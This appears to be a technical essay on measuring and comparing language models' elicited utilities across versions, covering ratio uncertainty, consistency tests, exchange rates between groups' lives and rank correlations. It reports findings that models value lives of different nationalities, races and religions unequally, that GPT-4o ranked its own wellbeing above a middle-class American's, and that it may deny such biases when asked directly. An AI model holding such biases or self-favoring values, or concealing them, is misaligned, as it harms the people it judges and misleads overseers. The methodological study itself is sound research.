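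*Resampling* estimates how uncertain a ratio is without assuming that errors are normal. The analyst draws a new data set of the same size from the original choices, with replacement, then refits the utilities and recomputes the ratio. This is repeated several hundred times. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar did this with all 388 travellers in the Swiss survey, and the standard deviation of the ratios, 3.3 francs, matched the delta method's estimate. With 50 travellers, it was 38.7 francs, nearly three times the delta method's 13.9. In 4 of the 200 resamples, the cost weight had the wrong sign.

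Daly, Hess and Ortúzar resampled whole people, because one person's choices are related. Repeated replies to one prompt are also related if the prompt's wording favours an option, so an analyst who wants to generalise to other wordings should resample whole prompts. An ordinary resampling interval is always finite, as Carson and Czajkowski note, so the analyst should also report how often the denominator changes sign. In the example where the denominator is 0.2, it would be negative in about 9% of resamples.

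A ratio's median and other percentiles exist even when its mean doesn't. Carson and Czajkowski simulated a ratio of two normal variables, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.51. The standard deviation of the ratio rose from 0.8 with 100 draws to about 12,800 with 100 million, but the median stayed at 0.97 from 1,000 draws onwards.

Logarithms also reduce the influence of large ratios, and they treat increases and decreases alike. The ordinary mean of a fourfold rise and a fourfold fall is (4 + 0.25)/2, or about 2.1, which looks like a doubling. The mean of their logarithms is zero. But a negative ratio has no logarithm, so this works only if the signs of both differences are clear.

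An analyst who only wants to know whether the ratio changed doesn't have to divide at all. The two versions have equal ratios when

N_old · D_new − N_new · D_old = 0

provided neither denominator is zero. Doubling all of one version's utilities doubles the left-hand side and its standard error, so the result of the test doesn't depend on the units.

For example, suppose the old version again has a numerator of 1.0 and a denominator of 0.2, and every standard error is still 0.15. If the new version has a numerator of 1.0 and a denominator of 0.5, the ratio falls from 5 to 2. The test quantity is 1.0 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.23, so sampling error could easily explain the fall. If the new version instead has a numerator of 0.2 and a denominator of 1.0, the test quantity is 0.96 with a standard error of 0.22, which is strong evidence of a change even though the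 old ratio has no finite interval.

The test is not very informative when both of one version's differences are close to zero, because the quantity is then small regardless of the other version's preferences. It also can't distinguish two versions with exactly opposite preferences, because reversing the signs of both the numerator and the denominator leaves the ratio unchanged. The analyst should therefore check the signs as well.

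### Differences that don't add up

More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the answers don't fit any set of utilities. If they do fit, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Large models rarely show preference cycles, but that doesn't establish that their gaps add up, because a model can rank A above B above C every time it answers and still give gaps that don't.

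Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether differences add up in dollar judgments that models made on behalf of a user. Each prompt briefly described what the user wanted, such as a low fare or a short trip, and asked for a single dollar amount. The judgments were about the user's preferences rather than the models' own values, but they show how well one utility scale can summarise a model's numerical answers.

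Ford and colleagues asked six models two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In item questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for one item. In offer questions, they presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two offers. They asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, for 4,500 calls per model. They assumed that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, and otherwise let each item have any value.

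With one consistent set of values, two checks should succeed apart from sampling error:

- **Path test.** The answer for moving directly from offer A to offer B should equal the answer for moving from A to an intermediate offer plus the answer for moving from there to B. Each model had 96 such comparisons.
- **Cross-format test.** The answer to an offer question should match the answers to two item questions. If the user would pay $400 for one flight and $340 for another, and both cost $300, the second should have to become $60 cheaper. Each model had 48 such comparisons.

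The table shows how often each model failed by more than sampling error would explain at the 95% level. It also shows the typical error left after Ford and colleagues fitted the best possible values, as a percentage of the average price.

| Model | Failed path test | Failed cross-format test | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
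| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

Failure rates measure how detectable an inconsistency is, not how large it is. Qwen failed least often but had the largest errors for flights and hotels, which suggests that its answers varied more from call to call, making inconsistencies harder to detect. Ford and colleagues also tested all the answers for each of nine users together, three users per domain. They rejected a single set of values for each of the nine users with five of the models, and for four users with Qwen.

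Some disagreements would change a decision. In 2% to 12.5% of the cross-format comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. Such reversals were rarer in the path test, at 4% or less. But splitting a path into more steps made the totals less accurate. In a small additional test with four paths, GPT-OSS's average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen.

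The errors for hotels are harder to interpret because each fit had only three values, one for each kind of room, to match 23 answers. In the other domains, each fit had 19 or 21 values to match 38 or 39 answers. Hotel prices also ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night. If a dollar matters more to the user when the room is already expensive, subtracting the price is the wrong formula, and the answers could fail the test even though they reflect consistent preferences. This objection is weaker for flights and apartments, where the errors were small but the answers still often failed the test.

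### Adding a third option

A related requirement is independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that the models satisfied least well in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In this test, the models received no description of a user. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, A and B, then chose again after the test added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either.

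The study scored each comparison as 2/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the change in the log-odds of A against B. A score of 1 means the odds did not change. Average scores for the twelve models ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single comparison, a score of 0.92 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.12 means a factor of about 15.

These scores can't be compared directly between models, because d grows with choice consistency. Of the twelve models, Llama 3.1 8B responded most weakly to a given difference in value and Gemma 4 most strongly, about forty times as strongly as Llama. Some of the difference in their scores therefore reflects the unit of utility. Dividing the change in log-odds by a reference gap from the same version would be a better way to compare versions.

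The models still ranked the portfolios consistently. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and cycles were rare. The strength of their preferences did change, and difference ratios, unlike rankings, measure that strength.

### What inconsistency does to a comparison between versions

**Example.** A model prefers A to B in 73% of its replies, B to C in 73%, and A to C in 80%. The gaps are 1, 1 and 1.39, although the first two imply that the third should be 2. Any two of these gaps are enough to place B on a scale from C (0) to A (1), but they give different results:

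| Pairs the analyst asked about | Position of B |
|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.50 |
| B–C and A–C | 0.72 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.28 |

An analyst who used one row for the old version and another for the new one would report a large change in values even if the model had not changed. This could happen by accident. The fitting procedure of Mazeika and colleagues concentrates on pairs with close provisional scores, so two versions may answer questions about different pairs. Giving both versions the same pairs, in the same format and with the same number of options, removes this cause of spurious change.

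Prompt wording can have a similar effect. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the risk-aversion parameter is the weight on risk divided by the weight on return, so it doesn't depend on the unit of utility. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.0091 with the main prompt, 0.0058 with a reworded one and 0.0002 when the prompt listed the same figures in a compact format. The denominator was at least 17 standard errors from zero each time, so a near-zero denominator doesn't explain the differences.

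Confidence intervals don't include this kind of error. Ford and colleagues divide each answer into the part that the best-fitting utilities explain, a discrepancy that persists across calls, and random variation between calls. Extra calls average out only the random variation, so a Fieller interval or a resampling interval for a fixed set of questions narrows around a ratio that might have been different with other questions.

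If the discrepancies are the same in both versions, a comparison with identical questions can still detect a change. But retraining may also change the discrepancies, such as how strongly a third option affects the model's answers. To check for this, an analyst can compute the ratio by two methods in each version, such as directly and through an intermediate outcome. If the two methods give 0.50 and 0.72 for the old version, a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 by the first method is weak evidence that the model's values changed.

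## Exchange rates between quantities of outcomes

A difference ratio of 0.6 is hard to interpret without its reference pair. An *exchange rate* is easier to read because it is stated in goods rather than utilities. For example, it can be the number of lives in one country that a model values as much as one life in another. It needs no link between versions, but it depends heavily on how strongly the model responds to numbers. If a new version responds less to the number of people an outcome saves, its exchange rates between groups can rise sharply even though its preference for one group over another is unchanged.

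### From choices to a rate

Mazeika and colleagues start with a list of goods, such as people from various countries, and a list of quantities. Each outcome has the form "N units of X", for example 10 people from Japan saved from terminal illness. The forced-choice procedure gives every outcome its own utility score, and nothing in the fit requires 100 lives to score higher than 10. In a second step, they fit a curve to the scores of each good:

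U_X(N) = a_X · ln N + b_X

The intercept b_X is the utility of one unit, because ln 1 = 0. The slope a_X measures sensitivity to quantity. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69 · a_X to the utility, so going from 1 life to 2 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

To find how many units M of good Y are worth N units of good X, set the two curves equal:

a_Y · ln M + b_Y = a_X · ln N + b_X

M = N^(a_X / a_Y) · e^((b_X − b_Y) / a_Y)

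The exchange rate is M/N. If both goods have the same slope a, the exponent of N is 1 and the rate is

M/N = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a)

Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number k and adding a constant c changes each slope a to k·a and each intercept b to k·b + c. The constant c cancels in b_X − b_Y, and k cancels in both fractions, so the rate doesn't change. A change in choice consistency that affects all outcomes alike cancels for the same reason.

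When the slopes are equal, the logarithm of the exchange rate is a difference ratio. Its numerator is the utility gap between one unit of X and one unit of Y, and its denominator is a, the utility gap between e (about 2.7) units of a good and one unit of it. A small a therefore causes the same problems as a small denominator in any other difference ratio, and taking the exponential to recover the rate magnifies them.

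When the slopes differ, the rate depends on the starting quantity. Suppose X has a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 0, while Y has a slope of 0.3 and an intercept of 0.3.

| Units of X | Units of Y with the same utility | Units of Y per unit of X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 171 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3,679 | 3.7 |

Y is more valuable than X below about 20 units and less valuable above that. Two versions of a model could both have these same curves and still seem to disagree if an analyst compared one at 10 units and the other at 1,000.

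The exchange rate also depends on which good the comparison starts from. Starting from 100 units of X gives a rate of 1.7 units of Y per unit of X, but starting from 100 units of Y gives a rate of 1.5. Mazeika and colleagues combine forward and backward comparisons so that the rate from X to Y is the reciprocal of the rate from Y to X. The geometric mean of the two rates, 1.6, has this property. They can then state every rate relative to one pivot good, such as lives in the United States.

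### The indifference point and its estimate

If a model is indifferent between one unit of Y and three units of X, any transformation of the utilities that preserves order will leave it indifferent, because equal utilities stay equal. In principle, then, an exchange rate requires only an ordinal scale, but estimating one from a fitted curve also depends on the distances between utilities.

Suppose 1, 10 and 100 units of X have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the same quantities of Y have scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The fitted logarithmic curves are parallel, so a unit of Y is worth 3.2 units of X at every quantity. Squaring all six scores preserves their order, but refitting the curves by least squares changes the rate to 1.3 units of X per unit of Y at one unit of Y, 4.2 at ten and 13 at a hundred. The estimate therefore relies on the random-utility model to get the distances between scores right,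 and on scores rising with the logarithm of quantity.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. They drop a good from the analysis if its mean squared error exceeds 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 in a score. An error that large in the height of one curve would change the exchange rate by a factor of 2.1 at a slope of 0.3, and by a factor of 9.4 at a slope of 0.1. The cutoff also doesn't screen out goods whose scores barely change with quantity, because a nearly flat line is easy to fit.

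### When a model becomes less sensitive to numbers

That weakness matters most in comparisons between versions. Suppose two versions of a model both score one life in group X 0.3 higher than one life in group Y. If the first version has a slope of 0.3, its exchange rate is e^(0.3/0.3), or 2.7 lives in Y for one in X. If the second has a slope of 0.1, its exchange rate is e^(0.3/0.1), or 20. In the Bradley–Terry model, both versions would choose group X in 57% of their replies when the numbers were equal. They would differ in how often they saved ten people rather than one from the same group, which would be 67% of the time for the first version and 56% for the second.

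An analyst who saw only the two rates might report that the new version had become far more biased against group Y. The rates can't rule that out, because a gap three times as wide would have raised the rate by the same amount. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs a utility difference from outside the comparison, such as the gap between two outcomes that have nothing to do with either group:

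| Version | Gap between groups | Slope | Gap between unrelated outcomes | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| New, less sensitive to numbers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| New, wider gap between groups | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 20 |
| New, same values, tripled consistency | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |

Dividing both the group gap and the slope by the gap between unrelated outcomes shows which of them changed relative to it. The unrelated outcomes serve as the reference pair, so the conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the gap between them stayed the same. Still, publishing the group gap and the slope alongside the exchange rate lets readers see how much each contributed to a jump in the rate.

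A shallow slope also makes the rate very uncertain. If the slope estimate of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.03, its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. With the gap held at 0.3, the rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 1,500.

The opposite change can hide a preference. At a slope of 3, the same gap of 0.3 gives a rate of 1.1, which looks nearly equal. The model would almost always save the larger number of people, but it would still favor group X in 57% of its replies when the numbers were equal. In the extreme case, a model that always saved more people and used nationality to break every tie would have an exchange rate of almost exactly 1.

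Scores from newer models show how much the slope matters. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the lives-saved questions on seven models. It didn't compute exchange rates, but it lists each model's highest and lowest scores. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian scored −2.57, saving one Hindu −2.87 and saving 1,000 Christians +2.49. The scores for the two single lives differ by 0.3, as in the example above, but the slope is 0.73. If the curve for Hindus has the same slope, one Christian life is worth 1.5 Hindu lives to the model.

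The study also checked that utility rose with the number saved. Within a single religion, species or country, the rank correlation between number and utility averaged 0.9998. This rules out confusion between large and small numbers, but it doesn't measure how steeply utility rises, since any positive slope would give a correlation of 1.

Exchange rates between human and animal lives are unreliable when the fitted curves extend far beyond the data. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving one cockroach scored −2.49, saving two scored −2.13 and saving sixty scored −1.94, while saving one human scored +2.15. A logarithmic curve through the scores for one and sixty cockroaches makes one human worth about 10^15 cockroaches, but a curve through the scores for two and sixty makes one human worth more than 10^33. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond sixty cockroaches, so the only safe conclusion is that the model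 prefers saving one human to saving sixty cockroaches.

### The rates for GPT-4o

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. It valued Nigerian lives most, at about 20 times the value of American lives. It also valued one atheist life roughly as much as ten Christian lives. If the slopes are similar, an exchange rate of ten means that changing the nationality of the people saved affected GPT-4o's answers as much as multiplying their number by ten.

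A second set of questions concerned wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year in full health). GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues called this selfishness. They also noted that GPT-4o may deny favoring any country when asked directly, so such preferences appear only in many indirect comparisons.

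The newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* show a similar pattern to earlier results for countries but not for religions. GLM-5.1's three highest-scoring country outcomes were saving 60 people in Nigeria, in Sudan and in Ethiopia, and its three lowest were saving one person in Norway, in Saudi Arabia and in Germany. Its scores for religions imply much smaller differences than GPT-4o's. Saving one atheist scored −2.19 and saving one Christian −2.26, and the scores for saving one and 1,000 Buddhists give a slope of 0.61. If the same slope applies to all groups, one atheist life is worth about 1.1 Christian lives rather than ten.

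Part of the difference could come from the method. The later study set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated replies nearly identical, so they provide little information about the size of a preference.

### A rerun on the models of 2025

In October 2025, an independent writer applied a similar method to newer models, with groups defined by race, sex, immigration status and religion. The models fell into four rough clusters.

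Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models were the closest to GPT-4o, with clear differences between almost all the groups in each category. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one Black life was worth about 8 white lives, and one South Asian life about 18. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 12 and 17.

GPT-5 treated nearly all racial groups alike but valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had almost the same pattern, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 belonged to the same cluster. The smaller variants GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano also valued white people less than other groups and men less than women, but they had other strong preferences that GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 Mini valued one woman's life as much as 4.35 men's lives, a much larger gap than in GPT-5. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast had roughly equal rates across race and sex.

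GPT-4o ranks many groups by preference, while GPT-5 values groups nearly equally, with one exception. This difference may not reflect a change between versions, because the published GPT-4o rates are for countries and religions, while the clearest GPT-5 rates are for races. The variants of GPT-5 also differ from one another, so comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 Mini would have led to a different conclusion about the same release. Measuring change over time requires comparing models of the same size on the same goods.

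The figure of one twentieth also has more than one explanation. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the gap between white and other lives was about three times the slope. That could mean a large gap with a steep slope, or a gap of 0.3 with a slope of 0.1. Similarly, Grok 4 Fast's equal rates could reflect an absence of group preferences or a steep slope. The writer who ran the comparison believed that xAI had trained for equality on purpose, but the rates don't show what caused them.

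The immigration results depended on wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" the most of any group, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans and about 7,000 times that of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. "Illegal aliens", a term for largely the same people, ranked second to last, above only ICE agents. GPT-5 also valued "illegal aliens" less than the other immigrant groups, which it valued about equally.

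These rates measure the model's response to a description, including its tone. A similar problem affects the finding that GPT-4o is selfish. In a small test on GPT-4o-mini, life years were worth far more when they went to "you" than when the prompt added that "you" meant an AI assistant. They were worth even less when the prompt described the assistant in the third person. The original question may partly have measured how a model responds to the word "you".

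### What the question asks

Critics of the GPT-4o results argued that the models might not be answering the question the researchers intended. A model asked which implied state of the world it prefers might be choosing who lives, or it might be choosing the better of two pieces of news.

The difference affects what a rate means. Suppose the news is that doctors have cured someone of malaria. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, this is good news. In the United States, where it is rare, the news also suggests a possible outbreak. A person could value both lives equally and still prefer the news from Nigeria.

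One critic found signs of this in GPT-4o-mini, which at first chose receiving $30 over saving a person from terminal illness in 68% of replies. When asked to explain, it wrote about the tangible benefit of the money and didn't mention that the person would die. The critic then rewrote the options to state what happened to both parties. In one, the person lives and you receive nothing, and in the other, you receive $30 and the person dies. GPT-4o-mini then chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time. When the critic made the same change to the full experiment, both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

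Mazeika replied that the study had always meant to measure preferences over implied states of the world. On this view, stating explicitly that the other group dies describes a different state, so the utilities need not be the same. The researchers had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", to exclude differences in the quality of health care, and the exchange rates had barely changed. Terminal illness occurs everywhere, so mentioning it reveals little about a country. When Mazeika ran the same $30 prompt, the model chose the life in over 95% of replies, and the fitted utilities ranked nearly all sums of money below any life. When the critic tried again, the model's probabilities shifted between runs, sometimes favoring the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10.

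The reply is a better defense of the measurement than of how the results are described. If a rate of ten applies to the state of the world that a report implies, and shrinks when the prompt specifies who dies, then it isn't the value the model places on a life in the ordinary sense. Using identical prompts removes only part of the problem when comparing versions, because a new version may process the same prompt differently. If it treated the prompt as a choice, for instance, while the old version treated it as two pieces of news, its rates would change even if its values had not.

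Option order adds to the difficulty because it can decide the answer. With the options in the $30 question reversed, GPT-4o-mini chose the life 99.999% of the time. Averaging the two orders counts the model as indifferent between such options, which widens the indifference point into a range. For example, GPT-4o's choices between money and a car show only that it values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000.

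Another objection was that the two-step fit can put quantities in the wrong order. Because the first step treats every quantity as a separate outcome, it sometimes scored $600,000 above $800,000, and such an error also affects the scores of outcomes the model compared with either sum. Building the logarithmic curve into the first step would prevent this. Mazeika answered that fitting the outcomes separately lets researchers check whether the logarithmic form is right, whereas a combined fit would assume it. The misordered pairs mostly disappeared when the researchers asked the model about every pair, which took many more queries.

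### From stated rates to decisions

Olli Järviniemi, another reader of the paper, questioned the phrase "willing to trade off". The phrase might suggest that GPT-4o would advise a government to sacrifice ten American soldiers to save one Japanese soldier, weight Japanese lives ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or, if it ran a company, accept ten times as many workplace deaths in the United States as in Japan. A curve fitted to one-letter answers doesn't establish any of these predictions, but researchers could test each one by putting the model in that situation and varying the nationalities.

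Mazeika answered that values about hypothetical situations are worth studying in their own right. People would worry if someone professed hatred for the citizens of a country, even before knowing whether that person would harm them. The paper also includes a test with free-form questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time. This shows that the two ways of asking agree fairly well, but the free-form questions were also hypothetical.

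*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* later tested whether models do better work when a preferred outcome depends on it. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was the best submitted. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, with a confidence interval that included 50%, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. An explicit appeal to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

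A model that doesn't write better essays to save lives might still apply its exchange rates when asked how to distribute aid. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* cites work by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations followed their measured preferences. The null result is therefore evidence against treating the utilities as motives, but weaker evidence about their influence on advice.

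*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates models' preferences from their play in three games where private gain conflicts with the common good. The utility function has weights on the player's own payoff, the other players' payoff, inequality and the environment, and an exchange rate is the ratio of two weights. The paper reports medians because the rates have no upper limit and a few are very large. Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, but preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict what models did in the games. An exchange rate is thus more likely to predict a decision if it was estimated from similar decisions.

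Exchange rates also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Mazeika reported that the rates were much closer to 1 when models could reason, and compared the two sets of results to quick and deliberate judgment in people. Reasoning might weaken the preference between groups, or it might make the model give the numbers more weight, which would bring the rates closer to 1 without changing the preference. Asking about equal numbers from each group, with and without reasoning, would help to distinguish these explanations. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether rates also shift with the context in which a developer deploys the model.

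### Asking for the price directly

Some studies avoid the logarithmic curve by varying a price until the model changes its answer. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept an inconvenience. It defined the price as the sum at which a model accepts half the time, and estimated it with a logistic regression on the yes-or-no answers. The offers usually lie on both sides of the price, so the analyst doesn't have to extrapolate and the shape of the fitted curve matters less.

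The method also shows when a model has no price. When offered money to undergo a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold, four of the models accepted for €1 to €5, while GPT-4o required almost €150. Mixtral refused every offer, so any price estimated for it from a fitted curve would have been meaningless.

He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, used this approach to find how much compensation five models would accept on a user's behalf for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They offered from $1 to $25 and varied only the user's country, covering 193 countries. GLM-5.2 accepted $1.10 on average for users in Africa and $6.30 for users in Europe. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the averages were $2.30 and $6.60.

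These rates run in the opposite direction to the ones for lives. GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, gave its highest scores to saving people in Nigeria, Sudan and Ethiopia, and some of its lowest to saving people in Norway and Germany. A likely explanation is that the price of an hour follows local earnings. Mean income accounted for more than 80% of the variation between countries in the prices from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each kind of rate applies only to a particular good and question, so neither measures how much a model values people from a country in general.

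Wording can also change direct prices. Under two versions of the prompt, Mistral Large 3 accepted between $9 and $18 on average, depending on the continent. Under a third version, its price was $25 for all 193 countries. That was the highest offer, and He and colleagues recorded any higher price as $25. The exchange rate between every pair of countries was therefore exactly 1, but this does not show how the model would treat them if the offers went higher.

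### Comparison with human rates

Most of these rates have no correct value to check against, but researchers can test whether a model reproduces the trade-offs that people make. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues presented GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans with pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied at random in income, age at death, hardship at work and other respects. Because of this random variation, the researchers can use the choices to estimate how much income makes up for a lost year of life, which is an exchange rate.

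For longevity and hardship at work, GPT-5.4's exchange rates were within 50% of the human ones and not statistically distinguishable from them. Abdel Haq and colleagues collected the model's answers before anyone had published the human results, so it could not have learned them from its training data. A person's choices also correlated more strongly with GPT-5.4's choices (0.33) than with another person's (0.22). An error of up to 50% is substantial for a policy that depends on the figure, but it is small compared with a tenfold or twentyfold exchange rate between groups.

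The match is better evidence for the method than for any reading of GPT-5.4's own values, because the model was prompted to choose as a person would. It also concerns quantities that people trade off all the time. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) studied another familiar trade-off, between money and travel time, and found that a language model, like people, would pay more to save time when the prompt gave it a higher income. But a 10% rise in income raised the amount it would pay by less than 3%, a much weaker response than in human travelers. The model, again like people, also paid more when the choices on offer put a higher price on time, so two versions of a model should be compared on the same set of choices.

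## Rank correlations and the preferences all models share

An exchange rate compares only two goods, but a study may fit utilities to hundreds of outcomes. A *rank correlation* measures how similarly two versions rank all these outcomes, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. It tends to be high for any two capable models, because nearly all of them rank a cure for a disease above a war. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a new version kept its predecessor's values.

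### Rank moves and reversed pairs

Spearman's rho (ρ) measures how far outcomes move. The analyst ranks the n outcomes from best to worst in each version and finds the difference d between each outcome's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For two unrelated orders, Σd² averages n(n² − 1)/6, which makes rho zero. Rho is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the observed Σd² to this average.

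Kendall's tau (τ) counts pairs instead. If the two versions prefer the same outcome in C pairs and opposite outcomes in D pairs, then

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

The share of pairs whose order reversed is (1 − τ)/2. A τ of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs reversed, or about 6,200 pairs for 500 outcomes.

Suppose the old version ranks five outcomes A, B, C, D, E. The table gives two possible orders for the new version.

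| New order | Reversed pairs | Σd² | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, E, D | 2 of 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A, D, E | 2 of 10 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Tau is the same in both rows because two pairs reversed in each. Rho is lower in the second row because A fell two places, and rho squares each change in rank, which gives one long move more weight than several short ones. Tau is easier to interpret for forced-choice data, since each reversed pair is a question that the two versions usually answer differently.

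### What ranks leave out

Rho and tau depend only on order, so they don't measure magnitude. Suppose the old version gives outcomes A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the new version gives them 1, 0.1 and 0. Rho and tau are both 1. But a coin toss between A and C has an expected utility of 0.5 for both versions, so if the utilities also govern choices between gambles, the old version would choose B over the coin toss and the new version would choose the coin toss.

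Pearson's correlation r uses the scores themselves. If u(x) and v(x) are the two versions' scores for outcome x, and ū and v̄ are their averages over all outcomes,

r = Σ[u(x) − ū]·[v(x) − v̄] / √( Σ[u(x) − ū]² · Σ[v(x) − v̄]² )

Pearson's correlation, r, subtracts the averages, which removes any shift, and its denominator removes any change of scale. In the example r is 0.65, so it detects the fall in B. But a single extreme outcome can dominate r. Suppose one version scores four everyday outcomes at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the other scores them at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and both score an asteroid impact at −20. Then r is 0.98, although the versions disagree about every choice that doesn't involve the asteroid. Spearman's rho is 0 and Kendall's tau is −0.2.

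Cosine similarity has the same formula without the averages:

cos = Σ u(x)·v(x) / √( Σ u(x)² · Σ v(x)² )

Multiplying all of a version's scores by a positive constant doesn't change their cosine similarity with another version's scores, but adding a constant does. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 have a cosine of −1 with scores of −1, 0 and 1, as they should, because the preferences are exactly opposite. Adding 10 to every score changes no choice but raises the cosine to 0.99. Analysts who use cosine similarity therefore need to subtract the mean from each version's scores first, which makes the cosine identical to Pearson's correlation.

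| Statistic | After adding a constant to one version's scores | After multiplying them by a positive number | After any other order-preserving change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | Same | Same | Same |
| Kendall's τ | Same | Same | Same |
| Pearson's r | Same | Same | Can change |
| Cosine, scores not centered | Can change | Same | Can change |

### A high correlation with every domain reversed

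Suppose fifty outcomes fall into five domains of ten: medical advances, public policies, personal gifts, office chores and disasters. Both versions prefer every medical advance to every policy, every policy to every gift, and so on down the list. But within each domain, the new version exactly reverses the old version's order.

The ten outcomes in a domain move by 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 places, and the squares of these numbers add up to 330. For five domains, Σd² is 1,650, so

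ρ = 1 − 6·1,650 / (50·2,499) = 0.92

Each domain contains 45 pairs, all of them reversed. That makes 225 reversed pairs out of 1,225, and

τ = (1,000 − 225) / 1,225 = 0.63

Rho was 0.92 even though the new version reversed the order of outcomes within each domain. It stayed high because no outcome could leave its domain, so none moved more than 9 places out of a possible 49. If the new version had shuffled each domain at random instead, rho would have averaged 0.96. A reader who saw only rho would probably conclude that the model's values had hardly changed, but a correlation this high is possible even when the two versions' rankings within each domain are unrelated.

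Reporting the correlation separately for each domain solves this problem, since in this example it would be −1 in all five. This matters in practice because Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the deployment context shifted rankings inside some domains but left the broad order of categories intact.

Each domain needs enough outcomes for its rank correlation to be reliable. If two rankings of n outcomes are unrelated, rho varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used 136 to 168 outcomes per domain, which lowers the standard deviation to about 0.08.

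It also helps to list the reversed pairs and the outcomes that moved furthest, because a correlation doesn't identify what changed. Many reversals will be between outcomes that both versions rate nearly equal. Tau counts a shift from 51–49 to 49–51 as much as one from 95–5 to 5–95, so the list should start with pairs in which both versions had a clear preference.

### Do models' utilities converge?

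Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, even when the models come from different developers. They call this *utility convergence*. They computed the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models and ordered the results by MMLU score, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-4o. They suggest that the utilities converge because the models are pre-trained on overlapping data.

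Because a cosine depends on the zero point, the result is meaningful only if the scores were centered. Mazeika and colleagues call their cosines correlations but don't state how they normalized the scores, though indirect evidence suggests they centered them. They use Pearson's correlation in their robustness checks and describe the resulting grids as similar to the cosine matrix. *Extracting utility functions from LLMs*, a blog post that reimplements the method, scales each model's utilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 during fitting. The post's code is not the original, but this scaling would make the cosines equal to Pearson correlations, and it fits the reported range of utilities, from about −3 to 3.

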